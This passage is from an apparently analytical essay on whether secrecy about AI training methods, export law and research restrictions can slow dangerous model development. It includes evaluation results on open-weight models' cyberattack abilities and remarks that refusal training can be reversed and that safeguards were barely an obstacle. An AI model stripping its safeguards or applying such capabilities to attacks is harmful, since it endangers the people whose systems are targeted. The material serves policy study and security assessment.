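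Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the chip controls. But Moonshot helped make Muon work at scale and can use everything DeepSeek publishes, so it evidently still needs chips even with good methods. The delay would also recur with every release, so a compute shortage could eventually set Moonshot back much further than a fixed lag in learning new methods would.

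### Signs that Chinese labs are closing their models

The objection depends on Chinese laboratories continuing to publish, and they may stop. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open models, had shown signs of moving toward closed releases. But Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek has released V4's parameters and code under the permissive MIT licence (DeepSeek).

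A company that closes its best models will probably publish less about how it trained them, because the commercial reasons for closing a model also apply to its training methods, especially once the company is close enough to the frontier to have a competitive advantage to lose. It could still describe its methods without letting anyone download the model.

This would weaken the objection only for some actors. Small groups and smaller states would lose one of their best sources of models and methods, and American developers would lose papers they also learn from. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would still know the methods they had invented, so American secrecy would still not keep those methods from them.

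## Whether law can keep efficiency methods secret

Premise 4 is that firms or states can keep efficiency methods from spreading beyond the frontier developers. A firm's precautions protect only methods that no one else knows, and a state's main tool is law. US law gives fairly good protection to a company that wants to keep a method secret, but it does very little to stop someone who lawfully has a method from publishing it.

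### Trade-secret law

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue over information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information can be a formula, a technique or a piece of code, so even a one-line equation could qualify. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

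Whether a rival breaks these laws depends on how it got the information. The 2016 Act prohibits "improper means" such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. DeepSeek was therefore free to work out methods that American companies had kept private, and to publish them. Publication also ends protection for everyone, because a generally known method is no longer a secret. When Nvidia published its 4-bit recipe, any laboratory that had privately found the same steps lost trade-secret protection for them.

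The law bars departing employees from taking secrets with them but lets them use their general skills elsewhere. California, where most American frontier developers are based, also doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

Courts are slow compared with how quickly rivals catch up. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding 22 months after the copying at Google began, while rivals matched o1 and nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in well under a year. US law can apply to conduct abroad if part of the offence took place in the United States, but an American court has little power to make a laboratory in Hangzhou stop using a method.

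### Export rules on know-how

US export regulations cover information as well as goods. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, defines exports to include sending technology or source code abroad and revealing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Describing technology to a Chinese citizen in a San Francisco office can therefore count as an export to China.

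The rules exclude anything already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting information on an open website is enough to exclude it. Submitting an algorithm to a journal or conference with the intention of making it public is also enough, even if the reviewers are abroad.

A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exclusion no longer applies once a company decides to keep a result proprietary. If an American company holds back a paper for six months for competitive reasons, the export rules cover the result until it publishes the paper.

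Export law helps keep a method secret only as long as the company that holds it chooses not to publish it. Nvidia, for example, needs a licence to ship its best chips to China, but it can publish the code for training on them online, where anyone in China can download it.

Even a secret method may not need an export licence. BIS warns that the regulations can cover an item without requiring a licence for it, because the requirement depends on the item, the recipient and the use. Training recipes don't obviously fit any entry on the control list. Most would probably fall into a residual class called EAR99, which companies can usually export without a licence unless the recipient or the use is restricted.

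BIS could tighten these rules by adding an exception for training recipes to the exclusion for published information. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a computer-controlled machine make a firearm, both of which can stay under export control after someone has posted them online. An exception for training recipes would be much harder to define because, unlike a firearm file, which has one use, the code that trains a dangerous model also trains harmless ones.

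### The 2025 rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further than earlier export rules by controlling model weights, a model's trained parameters. The weight controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that weights freely available to the public were exempt.

The limit also rose as developers released larger open models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. A Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a large enough model. The control also covered only the parameters, so it did not restrict the method used to train them.

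The control had little practical effect. In May 2025, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). BIS sent the White House a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The control on weights ended with the remote-access rule in November.

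### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic removed access for all users, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. The department withdrew the controls after a security review with the company, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

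Just Security noted that the power to send such letters was not new, but that this one was unprecedentedly broad. A similar letter could probably stop a company from sharing a secret training method with foreign nationals. Few people know any one method, so this would disrupt customers less than withdrawing a product. But some of those people may be foreign researchers who helped invent the method. The company could also apparently escape the requirement by publishing the method, unless BIS also changed the exclusion for published information.

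### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention if publishing the application would harm national security, even if the applicant never agreed to keep the invention secret. The office can renew the order each year.

The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications. A developer that wants to keep a training method secret has no reason to file one, since applications normally become public after 18 months, and a researcher who wants to give a method away doesn't need a patent.

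### An engineer with a 4-bit recipe

Suppose an American company has a private recipe for 4-bit training that is better than Nvidia's public one. One of the company's engineers posts the recipe online, emails it to a Chinese laboratory and then helps the laboratory install it.

| What the engineer does | Trade-secret law | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the recipe with the company's permission | No claim | Not covered |
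| Posts it without permission | Company can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges | Probably not covered once it is public |
| Emails the recipe after posting it | Weak claim if the recipe is already widely known | Not covered |
| Emails it without ever posting it | Strong claim | Covered, but may not need a licence |
| Installs it using only public information and general skill | No claim | Usually not covered |
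| Explains the company's unpublished fixes during installation | Strong claim | Covered, but may not need a licence |

The export rules restrict sharing a method with one laboratory more tightly than publishing it. The current exclusion for published information doesn't require anyone to get permission before publishing. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a paper published without the clearance required by a government grant would fall outside the export rules, but the scientist who published it could face penalties under other laws.

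If the engineer emails a recipe that is still secret, whether the email needs a licence depends largely on who receives it. BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything the regulations cover, including EAR99 technology. DeepSeek was not on a US blacklist when Nvidia's engineers worked with it, so the same email to DeepSeek would probably not have needed a licence then.

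Hands-on help was once easier to control. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) reproduces an older definition under which people released technology when they used experience gained in the United States for work abroad. The current definition covers inspection and spoken or written exchanges, but not the use of skill alone. A separate rule restricts Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction and missile programmes, even when they use only public information. That rule would not normally cover ordinary work for a commercial AI laboratory.

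### China's draft list

China now has AI methods of its own to protect, and on 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the aim as keeping core technologies from leaving the country.

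Rong (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of several conditions, including training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. The ranking test can cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used only about a tenth of the compute threshold, and its 1.6 trillion parameters are also below the limit, but Rong places it in the top ten.

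The controls would still not cover V4-Pro because DeepSeek has released it openly. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, would not qualify for the open-source exemption, so Baidu would need a licence to transfer its core technology abroad.

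Like the American rules, the draft can't make a public method secret again, but it may give Beijing more influence over what becomes public next. AsiaOne reports that the government promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some new releases will need permission. Exporters must already register certain transfers while the government prepares the final rules. In October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

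If Beijing began blocking such releases, the effect on outsiders would be much the same as if Chinese laboratories chose to close their models.

### Restricting research to protect a compute cap

A much more ambitious proposal would restrict efficiency research itself, not just its publication. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an international agreement that would do this. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that favours halting the development of superintelligence. Under the agreement, states would ban training above a compute threshold and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that increases general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train one model across many sites.

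The plan builds on a draft agreement that Scher and other MIRI researchers published in 2025. That draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s.

At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If training methods kept improving 10× a year, then within two years an unmonitored cluster of this size could train a model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, about twice V4-Pro's pre-training compute. At 3× a year, this would take a little over four years. The cap would probably slow progress, because developers could no longer discover methods by doing ever-larger training runs, but nobody knows by how much.

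Barnett suggests that governments could enforce the research restrictions by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret programme.

The same paper gives several reasons why this could fail:

- Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.
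- States might not let inspectors see classified research. Even a state with no secret programme would have to convince its rivals of that.
- AI systems that can do research would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

Interviews would also miss many of the people who find efficiency methods. Muon came from outside the large laboratories, and testing a new data filter can cost about $50. Barnett's 2025 study found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it examined. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored.

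Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips only difficult to reverse. A government with enough political support can find and confiscate hidden chips, but it can't delete every copy of a paper or make researchers forget a method. The restrictions would therefore have to begin before researchers find the methods that make small clusters dangerous, and Barnett sees no reliable way to tell when they are close to finding them. Even so, for now the paper recommends measures on chips, monitoring and diplomacy rather than limits on research.

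### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a ban on publishing training methods would face a serious constitutional challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens, and a training method is usually an idea expressed in mathematics or code. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, that the First Amendment protects source code. Under a compromise from that period, the export rules still exclude printed books of encryption code but can cover the same code in electronic form.

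Defenders of restrictions can cite a case about nuclear weapons, but it is a weak precedent for keeping efficiency methods secret. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The article concerned the design of a particular weapon, whereas a better optimiser or data filter has thousands of harmless uses and may bring any dangerous model only a few weeks closer. The government would struggle to show that publishing one such method would cause grave and immediate harm. It also dropped the *Progressive* case after about six months, when a newspaper published similar information.

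The objection is weaker against limits on private help. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Court stressed that the ban left people free to speak independently on any subject. Congress might similarly require engineers to get a licence before helping particular foreign laboratories, without restricting papers or open code. But a court might defer less to the government here, because a commercial laboratory is not a terrorist group.

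### The enforcement objection

Even a ban that courts upheld would be hard to enforce. Officials would have to decide which research counts, and many methods that make training cheaper also make models cheaper to run or more accurate in medicine. Officials would also have to detect violations, which could be as small as a few lines of code in a private message. A U.S. ban would not bind researchers in other countries, and the United States would learn less from its own universities while DeepSeek and others continued to publish.

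One reply is that a ban could help even if some people ignored it. Large companies have a lot to lose and mostly obey the law, so a ban could stop Nvidia from publishing polished code even if it didn't stop an anonymous blogger. This would make some methods harder to use, particularly for small groups that can't write such code themselves. But the code these companies have already published would still be available.

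Another reply is to police experiments through the computing power they need, which is easier to detect than an idea. This would work best for methods that researchers can test only in large runs, but it would miss a good deal of efficiency research. One of the larger tests described earlier, which revealed the late failure of a 4-bit recipe, took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster with the computing power of 16 H100s could run that test in about 25 days, and it would be small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft.

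Requiring a licence for hands-on help would be easier to enforce than either, because a vendor knows which customers its engineers work with. It would slow a foreign laboratory only if public code were not enough and the laboratory's own engineers couldn't do the rest.

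## Which excluded actors secrecy could slow

Secrecy about training methods delays only actors who would otherwise train a dangerous model themselves, since an actor that downloads or steals a finished model doesn't need the methods. This limits premise 5 in the case for secrecy, which is that the delay reduces danger.

### A rival state's laboratories

Chinese laboratories train their own models, so withholding methods can slow them, by perhaps one to six months on the earlier estimates. Leaks of methods from American companies also weaken export controls, and large laboratories are the best placed to exploit them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim argued that such leaks completely undermine the controls, because each new idea multiplies the compute a country already has. That is too strong, because a laboratory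 with a tenth of the leader's chips and no way to add more would still need a year or two to reach the leader's current level, even if it knew every method.

These laboratories can also gain capabilities without learning secret training methods. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Heim described a more direct route, stealing the finished model. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of a few terabytes at most, and a thief who gets it needs neither those chips nor the training method. A spy agency able to steal a secret method might therefore gain more by stealing the model.

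The military balance also depends on how many copies of a model each side can run. Heim noted that a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents. Chip controls limit that number, but keeping training methods secret doesn't.

### A small state with 1,000 chips

Suppose a small state runs 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days. The chips perform

1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

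At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $4.3 million.

In 2024, that was almost enough compute to pre-train either Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3, whose methods became public only at the end of December. In 2026, the same compute can train a considerably better model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash probably took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, which the same cluster could do in about four months. Its base model is roughly as good as that of V4-Pro, which DeepSeek in April placed 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models.

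Even at the lowest estimate of yearly progress, 3×, training with 3 × 10^24 FLOP using 2026 methods is equivalent to training with about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP using 2024 methods. Pilz and colleagues identify GPT-4, released in 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A small state would probably get a worse model than DeepSeek did from the same compute. DeepSeek has published its designs but not its training data, and the $4.3 million doesn't cover experiments, failed runs or experienced engineers.

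Now suppose the leading developers are withholding a method that gives a further 3× gain. With it, the 90-day run would be worth 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what V4.1-Flash needed. Without it, the state could make up the difference in several ways:

| Option | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same 1,000 chips for longer | 6 months | $8.6 million |
| Rent another 2,000 chips | None | $8.6 million |
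| Wait for public methods to improve 3× | 6 to 12 months | None |

A rich state that can buy chips freely would buy more of them to make up for the missing methods. An embargoed state might have to wait, because exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that rents even 1,000 H100s to that state's companies. Secrecy therefore delays an embargoed state by about six months, if it has a cluster.

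But the state can already download V4-Pro for free. Training its own model makes sense mainly if it wants something better than any open-weight model, and it is unlikely to achieve that with 1,000 chips when the laboratories releasing open models have tens of thousands. It might still want a model in its own language or one that doesn't depend on China, but secrecy would then mostly delay a project that adds little danger.

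### Non-state groups and downloaded models

A criminal or terrorist group has even less reason to train a large model. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. That fits in the memory of 13 H100s, which together rent for $26 an hour at the price assumed earlier.

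The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared the cost of cyberattacks using open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed Opus models, compared with $46 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are both open.

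Adapting a downloaded model is also cheap. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning V4-Pro on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $400 of chip time, though the group would briefly need several hundred chips to hold the data for updating every parameter. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI notes that people with the parameters can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's own tests, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

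### How far open models trail in cyberattack

A group that relies on downloaded models has to wait until a capability that first appeared in a closed model reaches an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at 4–7 months for cyberattack capabilities, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it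 comes from fewer tests. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders, so they were easier targets than well-defended real ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, had been the first model to do that, in April. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's parameters by 27 July, less than four months later.

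Kimi K3 was still much less reliable than the best American models, which completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. A lag measured by first successes can therefore understate how long a group must wait for a reliable tool.

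*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. The top open model was GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

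The lag in general ability is probably shorter. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months in the first part of 2026. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was 93 days behind.

| Source | Open model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
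| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models, early 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

Closed models have meanwhile made another large advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run. If open models keep trailing closed ones by as much as they have recently, one could do the same by mid-2027.

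Secrecy affects these groups indirectly, because the laboratories that release open models have to train them first. If withheld methods slow Zhipu or Moonshot by two months, everyone who relies on their releases waits two months longer. But a laboratory's decision about when or whether to release a model can matter much more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the model's parameters for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners. Holding them back for six months would have delayed small groups as much as secrecy would under fairly optimistic assumptions, provided no rival released an equally capable model. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their best models, more actors would have to train their own, and secrecy about training methods would matter more.

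### What defenders do with the time

Pilz and colleagues argue that developers with the most compute usually encounter a dangerous capability first and can use their better models to prepare defences before it spreads. In cybersecurity, that means finding and fixing flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. Mozilla did this with Firefox after getting access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Even one extra month is valuable to a defender who can fix bugs at that pace.

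Other software projects have been much slower to fix flaws. Mozilla got its access as Anthropic was starting Project Glasswing, which gives partners Mythos to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public record of them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in that record, only 217 of them labeled "fixed". Some findings were also of doubtful use, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

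The record leaves out a lot of work. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without appearing in it (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Still, it gives a rough idea of how much volunteer projects gain from extra time. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Secrecy would also cause a delay of about two months if methods leaked after seven months and the follower doubled its hardware every year. These projects lack people to check and repair code, so money for maintainers would probably help them more than further delay.

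Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A head start in finding flaws is therefore less useful if updates reach users slowly.

It is also uncertain how much harm the spread of these models causes. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from a few weeks earlier that an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up cyber incidents rather than caused a disaster. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged about as capable as Mythos, had been public for over a month with little effect that outsiders could see. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical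 flaws in popular software, Lambert largely kept this view but was more nervous about it.

If Lambert is right, delay is worth less than advocates of secrecy assume. But attackers may need more than a month to turn a new tool into a campaign, so the quiet first month is weak evidence. The disclosures are also hard to interpret, because defenders use the same models, and people can start to fix a flaw once defenders disclose it.

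### Where attack is easier than defence

A leading developer could be a year ahead and still have no defence against a biological attack, because a better model may not help much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein predictor that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor.

Governments can use the few months that secrecy provides for other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. These work even against someone whose model is as good as the defender's, but they require laws and international cooperation, which will probably take longer than that. Secrecy might still help if a government had already prepared the rules and needed a little more time to enforce them.

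Pilz and colleagues observe that a defender's advantage is greatest over individuals with little compute and smallest over well-funded states, which can train models close to the frontier. Open-weight models remove much of that difference, because an individual can download a model that a large laboratory trained.

Companies may not build defences unless they are paid to, so governments might have to commission them. Heim and Pilz recommend that developers warn governments about new capabilities early enough for them to act. Developers can give such warnings while keeping their training methods secret, but secrecy concentrates power in the few companies that hold the methods and makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise their work.

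### When a few consumer chips are enough

In the limiting case described earlier, consumer graphics cards are enough to train a dangerous model. Ten such cards running for a year perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 160 times less than the 1,000 H100s perform in 90 days. If methods improve 10× a year, the ten cards could train an equally good model after a little over two years of improvement. At 3× a year, it would take about four and a half years. Both estimates assume that efficiency gains carry over to very small training runs.

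At that point, not knowing the methods would be the main remaining obstacle to training such a model. Withholding a 3× efficiency gain would delay training by six months to a year, but a single leak would end the delay permanently, because people who already owned the cards would need nothing else that a government could easily withhold.

Downloading a comparable model would be much sooner than training one on those ten cards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, available since April 2026, is roughly as good as the model the cards might train in 2029.
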